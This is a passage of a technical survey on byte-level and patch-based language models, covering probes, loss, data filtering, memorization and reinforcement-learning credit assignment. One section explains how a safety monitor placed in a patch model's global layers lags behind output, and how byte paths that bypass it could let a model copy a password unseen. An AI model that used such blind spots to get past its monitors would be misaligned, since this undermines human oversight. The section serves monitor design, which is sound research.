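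The researchers then trained each model further in two ways, once only on exercises from the CUTE spelling test and once on ordinary text with 1% of such exercises. These are the CUTE scores, in percent:

| Parts that run at every byte | Exercises only | Mixed training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.0 | 31.2 | 62.6 |
| All attention, feed-forward in 2 of 12 layers | 64.0 | 23.9 | 44.0 |
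| Attention in 2 of 12 layers, all feed-forward | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Both parts in 2 of 12 layers | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Subword model, for comparison | 35.5 | 23.1 | 29.3 |

Byte-level attention accounts for most of the ability to handle characters. Byte-level feed-forward parts add about 19 points when that attention is present, but little without it. The four byte-level models scored within about two points of each other on three general benchmarks, so those benchmarks would hardly have revealed the difference in character handling.

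With 24 layers and four billion words of training data, the fully byte-level model averaged 76.6% and the subword model 39.7%. A model with 18 word-level layers near the start, the arrangement most like BLT and Bolmo, scored 54.9%. A model that alternated the same number of word-level layers with byte-level layers scored 68.1%. The best position for the byte-level layers differed between the two sizes, so the finding about attention is better supported than any ranking of layouts. All these models were small and trained on English.

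For someone tracing a spelling circuit, this suggests starting with attention between bytes. In a patch model, that attention is in the local encoder and decoder, which a study of the global model alone would leave out. (H-Net and Bolmo mostly use recurrent layers there, so the finding may not carry over to them directly.)

### Where to put a probe in a patch model

A probe or sparse autoencoder could read vectors from the encoder, the global model or the local decoder of a patch model. The encoder's vectors at patch boundaries are convenient in H-Net and Bolmo, which pass on only one byte's vector per patch. But few layers have processed these vectors, so they probably hold more about spelling than about plans or intentions. The global model does most of the computation and gives one vector per patch, so reading its vectors is closest to current practice with tokens. The local decoder gives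 one vector per byte, and everything that affects the next byte has to pass through it.

The global model looks like the natural place for a monitor, but its output is often out of date. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, call this patch lag. In their models, the decoder receives the following vector at byte $n$ of patch $\ell$:

$$u_n = \begin{cases} \tilde z_{\ell-1} + x_n & \text{before the last byte of the patch} \\ \tilde z_\ell + x_n & \text{at the last byte} \end{cases}$$

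Here $\tilde z_\ell$ is the global model's output for patch $\ell$, and $x_n$ is the encoder's vector for the byte. As in HAT, the decoder generates a whole patch, such as "(space)gave", using the global output for the previous patch.

A monitor in the global model would therefore first read a patch only after the model had written it. With BLT's patch "eorge R.R. Martin", the monitor would get no new reading until all 17 bytes were written. This delay matters if the monitor is supposed to stop a harmful string before it appears.

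The other problem is the term $x_n$, which carries information about the bytes to the decoder, bypassing the global model. The decoder needs it to keep track of which letter comes next. Other designs have similar paths. The model in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) also adds encoder vectors to the decoder's input. In the small patch model of Maliyawala and Lisal, the decoder has its own byte vectors and a window of 64 bytes. BLT-1B's decoder has a window of 512 bytes, which can hold several sentences.

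Vera Zúñiga's experiments give some idea of what a decoder can do with an old global output. Zúñiga limited BLT-1B to starting patches at about 10% of bytes, then forced an extra start at particular targets. The forced starts raised accuracy from 81.7% to 83.1% on names in Python code that repeat a nearby name, and from 19.0% to 51.8% on calculated numbers in maths solutions. So the model needs a fresh global output much more for arithmetic than for copying a nearby name.

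Other kinds of copying can need one too. Most of the final answers in the boundary test repeated a number from shortly before, and accuracy on them still fell by 19 points. None of these tests removed the global output entirely, so they don't show what the decoder can do alone. But they make it plausible that a monitor in the global model could miss some copying, such as a model repeating a password from its prompt letter by letter.

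Running the global model more often can reduce the lag. Zheng and colleagues add scratchpads, which are extra runs of the global model on the unfinished patch at points where the next byte is hard to predict. The model uses each result until the next update and then discards it. With 16-byte patches, scratchpads raised average accuracy on eight language tests from 48.0% to 54.2%, about the same as a flat byte model. A monitor could read each scratchpad before the model discards it, and so give an earlier warning. But scratchpads would be rare in predictable text, and the rest of a familiar harmful phrase may be easy to predict once the model has started it.

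For now, the cautious choice is to use one probe in the global model to monitor topics and intentions and another in the decoder to monitor exact strings. No one appears to have published a comparison of probes in these two places. Researchers could measure the bypass by replacing the global model's output with an average vector and checking which behaviours remain. Those behaviours would need a monitor in the local parts.

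### Do patches match units people can name?

A circuit diagram is easier to follow if its positions have recognizable labels, such as "the second name". HAT's patches are words by design, but learned patches may not match anything a reader would name. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), the conventional H-Net used for comparison splits "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", groups "ecking" with "the", and cuts "model" into three pieces. A modified version keeps "checking" and "model" whole.

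Researchers have several ways to score boundaries, and they measure different things. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, ask whether patches start where text is hard to predict. Their measure, boundary enrichment, uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next byte:

$$B = \frac{\text{average surprisal at patch starts}}{\text{average surprisal at all bytes}}$$

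If the average is 1 bit per byte and patches start at bytes that average 3 bits, $B$ is 3. Evenly spaced boundaries give a $B$ of about 1. With roughly a billion parameters, H-Net scored 1.19, while SOMBRERO, a variant trained to put boundaries at hard-to-predict bytes, scored 3.04 and predicted text slightly better. With about 2.2 billion parameters, H-Net scored 2.0 and SOMBRERO scored 3.1, but their prediction losses were almost identical.

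A patch can score well and still be hard to name. BLT's split of "George" after the "G" would count as a good boundary if the "e" was hard to predict. The result for the larger models also suggests that quite different boundaries can work about equally well, so training for better predictions may not push patches towards recognizable units. Developers could then choose more readable boundaries with little loss in prediction quality, although the study did not test this.

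A more direct check compares the model's boundaries with a reference. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of reference boundaries that the model found. *H-Net++* (2025) uses Persian morpheme boundaries as the reference, where morphemes are the smallest meaningful parts of words. The original H-Net scored 68.4% and the modified version 73.8%, so learned boundaries can match morpheme boundaries fairly well, though not exactly.

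Patch boundaries can also be compared with those of another model's tokenizer. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) defines the divergence between two sets of boundaries as 1 − F1 and confirms that Bolmo's boundaries closely match those of its old tokenizer. Labels made for the old tokens should therefore mostly fit Bolmo's patches.

But a faithful copy also keeps the tokenizer's bad splits. *The Right Byte First* (2026) tested Bwen-8B, a byteified version of Qwen3, on Amharic text with 87,132 characters. The model reproduced 99.87% of the original tokenizer's splits and divided the text into 111,600 patches. That is more patches than characters, so many patches contain only part of a character and have no readable label.

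Haltiuk proposes retraining a model's patch boundaries while preserving what it knows, but has not yet run the experiment. If this works, developers could give an existing model patches that are easier to trace. Haltiuk notes that it may be difficult because new boundaries also change the vectors that enter the global model. Probes and circuits found before the change would then need rechecking.

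## Measuring and attributing loss without tokens

Loss is easier to carry over to bytes than circuits are, because it adds up. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its units, each given the units before it. The text's total cost in bits is therefore a sum over its units $u_i$, which can be tokens or bytes:

$$-\log_2 P(\text{text}) = \sum_i -\log_2 P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$$

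Suppose "cat" is a single token and a subword model gives it a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. A byte-level model might give "c" 50% and then be certain of "a" and "t", so its losses on the three bytes are 1, 0 and 0 bits. Both models have a total loss of 1 bit on the word, but the subword model averages 1 bit per token and the byte-level model a third of a bit per byte, although neither predicts the word better. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that no reversible, deterministic tokenization changes the total information in a complete text. Researchers can therefore compare totals between models, but not averages over each model's own units.

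### Bits per byte and its limits

Bits per byte (BPB) divides the total by the number of bytes $B$, which is the same for every model. For a subword model that splits the text into $N$ tokens,

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i -\log_2 P(u_i \mid u_{<i}) = \frac{N}{B} \times \text{average bits per token}$$

A model that spends 4 bits per token on tokens of four bytes scores 1.

Bits per byte is fairer than a per-token average, but it still favors some tokenizers before training begins. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every unit the same probability. An untrained byte-level model always scores 8 bits per byte. An untrained subword model with 50,000 tokens averaging four bytes would score about 3.9, because each token takes 15.6 bits. The subword model scores lower without having learned anything because its vocabulary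 already reflects which strings are common.

A lower BPB doesn't reliably mean a more capable model either. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between BPB on a benchmark's text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 for grammar to −0.30 for school mathematics. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower BPB always went with better scores. The correlations were weak partly because the scores were noisy, and partly because BPB depends on the exact wording of an answer, while most tests only check whether it is right.

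A fair comparison also requires the same preceding text. In the comparison by Maliyawala and Lisal described earlier, both models predicted the same bytes from the same context. On windows of 2,048 bytes, the subword model's score on code rose from 0.600 to 0.843, because 2,048 bytes of code contain far more than the 512 tokens the model had handled in training. The patch model's score barely changed, from 0.656 to 0.669, so using the 2,048-byte windows would have reversed the models' ranking.

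### Byte probabilities from a subword model

To compare two models on the same stretch of text, researchers may need a subword model's probability for a string that ends inside a token. The canonical tokenization gives nearly the right probability for a complete text, but it can be badly wrong for an unfinished one.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example "Hello wor" in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. OLMo2-1B's tokenizer splits it into "Hello" and "(space)wor", and the model then gives "ld" a probability of about 0.05%. In training, "(space)world" was always a single token, so "ld" never followed "(space)wor". After "Hello" alone, the model gives "(space)world" a probability of 3%, so adding the first three letters of "world" makes the word about 60 times less likely.

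This is the prompt-boundary problem. A space at the end of a prompt can also cause it, because the space normally belongs to the next word's token. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) illustrates this with GPT-2. In Chinese and Japanese, the problem can occur even after a complete word, since some tokens span several words.

The solution is to add up all the token sequences that cover the prompt. These sequences start with the prompt's bytes, and their last token may run past its end. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, prove that this gives the exact probability of a text beginning with the bytes $x_1 \ldots x_n$:

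$$P(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{cover}(x_1 \ldots x_n)} P(t), \qquad P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) = \frac{P(x_1 \ldots x_{n+1})}{P(x_1 \ldots x_n)}$$

For "Hello wor", the sum includes "Hello" followed by "(space)world", "(space)work" or "(space)worry". If "(space)world" has a probability of 3% and all the alternatives together have 1%, none of them continuing with "l", the next byte is "l" with 75% probability.

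The number of covering sequences grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, so practical methods keep only those the tokenizer could produce and ignore the small probability the model gives to the others. Hayase and colleagues also use the fixed nature of BPE splits everywhere except near the end of a text, so the remaining sequences share a long beginning and differ only in a few short endings. On random 100-character prompts, their method, ByteSampler, processed an average of 0.72 more tokens than ordinary tokenization. The method of Phan and colleagues needed 2.09 more, even with stored intermediate results.

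Using ByteSampler to convert a model's token predictions into character predictions hardly changes the loss. OLMo2-1B's loss was 0.85 bits per character when it predicted tokens and 0.87 when it predicted characters through ByteSampler. Without ByteSampler's correction, the loss for predicting characters was 6.94 bits per character. ByteSampler works only for BPE tokenizers, but most current models use one.

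Researchers can measure the loss of both Olmo 3 and Bolmo on the same name or line of code. For Bolmo, they need to add the probabilities of the two versions of each byte.

### Where the bits fall

Equal totals can hide very different distributions. Wang and colleagues compared the losses of several models on the same two megabytes of text, spreading each token's loss evenly over its bytes. The table gives the percentage of bytes in each range:

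| Model | Below 0.001 bits | Below 0.1 bits | Above 4 bits | Above 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat byte model, 1B | 23.3 | 56.6 | 7.4 | 0.82 |
| BLT-1B | 25.7 | 59.2 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| H-Net, two stages | 23.1 | 56.2 | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| Subword model, 1B | 1.5 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 27.2 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The H-Net figures leave out tabs, line breaks and curly brackets, which H-Net predicted very badly, probably because its training data rarely contained them.

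The byte-level models have many more bytes with almost no loss and also more with high loss. The high losses concentrate near the starts of words and similar units, where the model must predict which unit comes next. When Wang and colleagues averaged the flat byte model's losses over the spans of subword tokens, most of the difference from the subword model disappeared. Averaging over fixed four-byte groups matched the subword model less closely, so where the boundaries fall matters as well as the average length.

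A tool that ranks single bytes by loss will therefore mostly pick out the beginnings of words. (The many predictable bytes also leave watermarks little room and affect per-token rewards and the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to an earlier version during reinforcement learning.) Adding up the loss over each span $s$ brings the ranking closer to that of a subword model:

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \ell_i$$

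The spans can be words, patches or the tokens of an existing tokenizer. Comparisons between models should use spans defined by one fixed rule, because two patch models may place patch boundaries differently.

### Filtering and selecting training text

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by removing it from the training text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the researchers ignored the loss on medical tokens but kept them as context. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a special "hidden" token.

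The second version worked best. It weakened medical ability in the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, so much that an unfiltered model could reach the same medical loss with less than 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 for filtering whole documents. Token filtering was also harder to undo by further training than RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a finished model. When the researchers later trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with hidden tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

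This filter chooses tokens by topic, so the uneven losses of a byte-level model don't affect it directly. Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens that strongly activated medical features in a sparse autoencoder, then extended the labels into spans by adding neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so as to mark all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". When they transferred the labels to a different tokenizer, they marked a new token as medical if a medical label covered any part of it. Transferring the labels to bytes is simpler because each byte can take the label of the token that contains it.

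A classifier that labels each byte separately would be riskier. If it marked only "cath", training on "eter" would still teach the model to finish the word. A span-based version would make one decision per word or phrase and mask all its bytes. It would also need a hidden symbol that ordinary text can't contain. Using one symbol per span, instead of one per byte, would hide the length of the missing word. In a model like BLT, the developers would have to check whether the symbol moves nearby patch boundaries.

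Selective training does depend on loss. Rho-1, a method from 2024, trains a model only on tokens that it predicts much worse than a reference model does. *ssToken* (2025) explains that the reference is a copy of the model with further training on high-quality text for the task. The score is the excess loss:

$$\text{EL}_i = \ell_i^{\text{model}} - \ell_i^{\text{reference}}$$

The gains from token selection can be modest. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compared selection methods on Llama-3.2-3B, with mathematics as the target skill. The average scores across general ability and mathematics were 29.8% for Rho-1, 29.4% for ssToken's method, 28.7% for training on all response tokens and 28.3% for random selection.

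The same formula can choose the wrong text when it is applied to bytes. Suppose the first three letters of "spider" have excess losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.1 bits and the rest have none, while one digit in a serial number has an excess loss of 1.6 bits. A ranking of single bytes puts the digit first, although the excess loss of "spider" totals 2.1 bits. Even if the method selected something from "spider", it might train the model on the "p" alone. The span-based version adds up the excess loss over each word, keeps the highest-scoring words until they fill a fixed share of the bytes, and trains on every byte in them. The reference model could then have any tokenizer, or none, because both models can assign a probability to the same word.

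*CHERRY* (2026) selects text by its role, such as a name, a key word in an answer or a turning point in reasoning, rather than by excess loss. These labels apply to stretches of text, so they should carry over to bytes with little change.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had been missing. Let $f$ be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. In the usual formula, which *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies to grammar, removing example $z_i$ from $N$ examples changes $f$ by about

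$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i)$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If $f$ is the log-probability of an answer, a negative result means that the answer would be less likely without the example, so the example helped produce it. A positive result means the example made the answer less likely.

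Influence can be computed for bytes as well as tokens, because the loss of a training example is a sum over its units, and so is its gradient. The influence of a span is therefore exactly the sum of the influences of its bytes. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the token version, in which the influences of the tokens in a training text add up to the influence of the whole text. A map of single bytes would be hard to read, though. A byte that the model predicts with near certainty usually has a gradient close to zero, so most of the influence would appear at the starts of words. Summing the influences of the bytes in each word would give a map much like current ones.

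Averaging and normalization need more care without tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) divides each text's loss by its number of tokens. If a 400-byte article has 100 tokens and a 400-byte piece of code has 200, this gives the code's total loss half the weight of the article's, whereas dividing by bytes would weight them equally. Rankings can therefore differ between a token-level and a byte-level model even if both have learned the same things. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* normalizes gradients so that sentences with large ones don't dominate. A byte-level model's gradients should be summed over the sentence before normalizing, because normalizing each byte separately would inflate the tiny gradients of predictable letters.

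A bigger worry is that influence functions may pick up shared spelling instead of shared meaning. The Bayesian study found that in small subword models, the most influential samples were those that shared many tokens with the text being explained. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test on pretraining data, warns that an example may score highly because of another feature it shares with the query. False matches could be more common in byte models, where even "spider" and "spine" share their first three units. Researchers could check for this by adding training passages that share spelling but not meaning with the query, and others that share meaning but not spelling. In a patch model, they could also compute influence from the global model's parameters alone, which may make the scores depend less on spelling.

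### Memorization tests

Memorization tests check whether a model can reproduce its training text, which matters for privacy and copyright. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which a sequence is *k*-extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the *k* tokens before it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses sequences of 64 tokens and tests their 32-token continuations.

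Replacing 32 tokens with 32 bytes would change the test, because the prompt and continuation would each be only about six English words long. A fair version would set both lengths in bytes, for example 128 each, and use the same passages for every model.

Partial scores are also a problem. A common one is the share of positions where the output matches the original. If the original has "spider" and the model writes "spared", a token-level score counts no match, assuming each word is one token. A byte-level score counts three matches out of six. A span-based score would count a word only if every byte was right, and would realign the texts after a missing letter.

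Some tests instead use the probability of the whole continuation, which the chain rule makes independent of the unit. If 128 bytes have an average loss of 0.1 bits each, the total is 12.8 bits and the probability is about one in 7,000. One surprising byte that adds 8 bits makes the passage 256 times less likely. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) points out the same weakness when the units are tokens, since a few unlikely tokens can ruin the score of an otherwise well-remembered passage. Reporting the loss on each word would show where this happens.

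Total probability is also safer than greedy generation, in which the model always writes the most likely next unit. Choosing the most likely byte can lead to a different word from choosing the most likely token, as in the earlier example of "ant" and "snake", so two models that assign identical probabilities to every string could get different results on a greedy test.

Byte-level models remove one complication in measuring memorization, because identical text always has the same units. In subword models it may not, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a near-copy in the training data should count as the same content even if it was tokenized differently. It is unknown whether byte-level models memorize less. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that subword models with larger vocabularies memorize more sequences, but extending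 that trend down to the 256 symbols of a byte vocabulary would be a guess.

### Models without a simple likelihood

All these methods assume that a model gives a probability for each next symbol, but some newer designs do this only in one of their modes or not at all.

*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* describes a version of BLT that generates several bytes at once by diffusion. The decoder starts with a block of masked bytes and fills in those it predicts with the most confidence, repeating this until the block is complete. It is trained to predict randomly masked bytes, and the loss for this task gives only an upper bound on a text's negative log-likelihood. A low loss therefore shows that the model assigns the text a high probability, but a high loss may only mean that the bound is loose.

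The developers also kept the ordinary next-byte loss in training, so the same model can run one byte at a time and give exact probabilities. These probabilities describe that mode, not the faster one. A third mode drafts a block with diffusion and then checks it against next-byte predictions. If the model always picks the most likely byte, the checked text is identical to what it would have written one byte at a time. Checking slows generation somewhat. The estimated memory traffic, which largely determines generation speed, falls by up to 81% with checking and up to 92% without it.

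Without checking, auditors have to rely more on samples. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier memorization tests used greedy decoding or a single query. A diffusion model's output can also depend on how many bytes it fills in at each step, so a test should cover the settings users will get.

Models that predict continuous vectors go further. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduces CALM, which predicts one vector for a chunk of several tokens, and a separate decoder turns the vector into text. *Physical Transformer* (2026) gives four tokens as a typical chunk and says that the decoder recovers them with over 99.9% accuracy. CALM still uses a tokenizer, but the same idea could work on bytes. It has no formula for the probability of a chunk, so its developers evaluate it with a version of the Brier score, which they estimate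 from samples. For a true continuation $y$, one form of the score is

$$2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2$$

Two independent samples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough for an unbiased estimate. The estimate adds one point for each sample that equals $y$ and subtracts one if the samples equal each other. If the model gives $y$ a probability of 70% and one alternative 30%, the estimate averages 0.82, the same value the formula gives. Like log loss, this score is best on average only when the model's probabilities are the true ones.

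Influence functions could still work on such a model, because $f$ can be any differentiable quantity, including the model's own training loss. Memorization tests would be affected more. A byte-level model can compute a probability of one in 7,000 in a single pass over the passage, but even a rough estimate from samples alone would take tens of thousands of attempts.

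## Rewards and credit assignment without tokens

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on judgements of its answers, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A judgement usually covers a whole answer, but the model writes the answer one unit at a time. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each unit contributed to the judgement.

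*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual reinforcement learning setup as a series of decisions. Each action is the next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the reward comes at the end. In a byte-level model the action is the next byte, so an answer of 100 tokens becomes about 450 decisions. Some training formulas give the same result either way, while others give different results without producing an error. No one appears to have published this kind of reinforcement learning on a byte-level language model, so most of these effects are predictions from the formulas.

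### The KL penalty and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains the language model, called the policy, to score well on it. A policy can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training:

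$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(u_t \mid x, u_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_t \mid x, u_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $u_t$ are its units, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. By the chain rule, the sum equals the log-ratio for the whole answer, and its average is the KL divergence between the two models. If "spider" has a probability of 4% under the policy and 2% under the reference, it adds log 2, or 0.69, whether it is one token or six bytes, so $\beta$ can stay the same. $\beta$ would need adjusting only if the software averaged the penalty over units instead of summing it.

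A subword model's penalty also includes differences in how the two models would split the same text. A flat byte model has no such differences, so its penalty measures only changes in the text.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r \mid x)}\right)$$

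The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss contains only the probabilities of whole answers, so it also works unchanged on bytes. It does imply a reward for each unit, which some newer methods use:

$$\hat r_t = \beta\left(\log \pi(u_t \mid x, u_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(u_t \mid x, u_{<t})\right)$$

A word's implicit reward is the sum of the implicit rewards of its bytes. Most of it will usually come from the one or two letters that were hard to predict.

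### Clipping

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy several times on the same batch of answers. To keep it from moving too far, PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(u_t \mid x, u_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_t \mid x, u_{<t})}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

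The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the choice was than expected, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If a good token's ratio has risen to 1.3, PPO clips it at 1.2, and that token no longer contributes to the gradient that would raise its probability. If the same change is spread evenly over four bytes, each byte has a ratio of about 1.07, so PPO clips none of them. The token's probability could more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07) before all four bytes reached the limit.

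Real changes are unlikely to be spread this evenly across bytes. A byte that already has a probability of 99% can't rise by more than about 1%, so most of an increase has to come from the bytes that are hard to predict, where clipping works much as before. The limit would loosen most for names and numbers, whose uncertainty is spread over several characters. It could also loosen for bad tokens, because the probability of a nearly certain byte can fall a long way.

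Multiplying the byte ratios within each word or patch and clipping the product would be better than setting a stricter limit per byte. A per-byte limit of 1.047 would restore the old limit when a change is spread evenly across a word's bytes, but it would stop the word's update far too early if the whole change fell on the first letter.

### Rewards that fade with distance

PPO usually estimates advantages with a value model $V$, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. *GraphChain* (2025), which trains a model to use tools, gives the standard formula:

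$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and text so far, and $r_t$ is the reward at that step. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes $\gamma = 1$ as common practice for language models. That leaves $\lambda$, for which 0.95 is a traditional choice. According to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), a reward on the last token then reaches a token $k$ steps earlier with a weight of only $\lambda^k$:

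$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006, \qquad 0.95^{450} \approx 10^{-10}$$

Only a small part of the reward reaches the start of a 100-token answer. When the same text is represented as 450 bytes, about one part in 10 billion of the reward reaches the start.

An accurate value model would reduce this effect, because its prediction would change at the point where the answer went right or wrong. But developers often train the value model on the same fading signal. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* therefore recommends $\lambda = 1$ for the value model. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, reports that this method keeps $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy, and that a later method, VAPO, adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the answer.

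For bytes, a $\lambda$ of about 0.989 would give the same decay per word as 0.95 does for tokens. A patch model could also estimate the value and apply the decay once per patch, so the value model would not have to score half-written words.

### Dividing by length

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$. *LearnAlign* (2025) gives the objective, in which $G$ is the number of answers and $|y_i|$ is the number of units in answer $i$:

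$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Every unit in an answer gets the same advantage, which carries over to bytes easily. The division by $|y_i|$ does not, because the number of bytes per token varies between texts. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* reports average unit lengths for English and German versions of the same kind of exam. At those averages, an answer of 1,200 bytes would have these lengths:

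| Unit | English answer | German answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 tokens | 280 | 360 |
| HAT patches | 232 | 199 |
| Bytes | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With Llama's tokens, GRPO gives the German answer about 22% less weight than the English one. With HAT's patches, the German answer gets about 16% more, and with bytes the two get equal weight. Answers to one prompt are usually in one language, so this mostly shifts weight between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, weight can shift in a similar way between those with a lot of code and those in plain prose.

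Some versions avoid part of the problem. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so counting bytes instead changes only one factor that all the group's answers share. With either version, developers would have to check the KL penalty. If they averaged the reward term over bytes but summed the penalty, the penalty would become about four times as strong relative to the reward.

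### One reward for the whole answer

Without clipping or length normalization, the update for an answer with advantage $A$ is

$$A \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(u_t \mid x, u_{<t}) = A\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side of the formula has no term for the unit of text, which supports the view that the choice between tokens and bytes matters little when the reward covers the whole answer or a long step within it. However, the gradient still depends on how the model computes the probability.

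Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested this in subword models by splitting some tokens into two while keeping the answers and rewards the same. In a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with other examples. Splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. This objective had no clipping or length normalization. The changes pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they would not fully average out.

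They also proved, for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables, that no reweighting of the updates can in general make two tokenizations agree. Suppose "ant" has probability 60%, "dog" 30% and "dig" 10%, and the model is rewarded for "ant". If each word is one token, all three share a table row. Raising "ant" lowers the score of "dog" more than that of "dig", because each reduction is proportional to the word's probability. With a step size of 1, the ratio of "dog" to "dig" falls from 3 to about 2.5. If the units are letters, the ratio stays at 3 because the update doesn't change the row for what follows "d".

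A subword model and a byte-level model could therefore learn somewhat different things from the same rewarded answer. Neural networks share parameters between contexts, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The effect on the finished model is also uncertain. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on school mathematics, one on the original tokens and one with a tenth of those tokens split. The model with the original tokens ended up more accurate in 14 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference in accuracy included zero.

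### Giving some tokens more credit

Many recent methods try to find the tokens that mattered most. Some focus on tokens where the policy has high entropy, often called forking tokens because the reasoning could branch there. In a byte-level model, these methods would have to sum entropy over each word or patch, as with loss, because ranking single bytes would mostly select first letters. BLT's patch starts are ready-made candidates because they already mark high-entropy points.

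Other methods use the reward model itself. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, ask whether raising a token's probability would also raise the reward. They compute the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's token scores, $g_t$, and compare it with the direction that makes the chosen token more likely, $k_t$. Each of the answer's $T$ tokens then gets its own share of the advantage:

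$$d_t = g_t^\top k_t, \qquad A_t = A\,T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the credit is. With Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, this gave higher average scores than GRPO on all four measures.

The policy and the reward model must share a tokenizer, because the method matches their tokens by ID. Any two models that read and write plain bytes meet this condition, though with Bolmo, researchers would first have to add up the two versions of each output byte. However, the gradient would be less meaningful for bytes. It estimates how the reward would change if one unit were replaced and the rest of the answer stayed the same. Replacing the token "spider" with "ant" gives a readable sentence, but replacing the "s" with an "a" gives "apider". Averaging the credit over each word would make it smoother, but the credit would still be based on misspellings.

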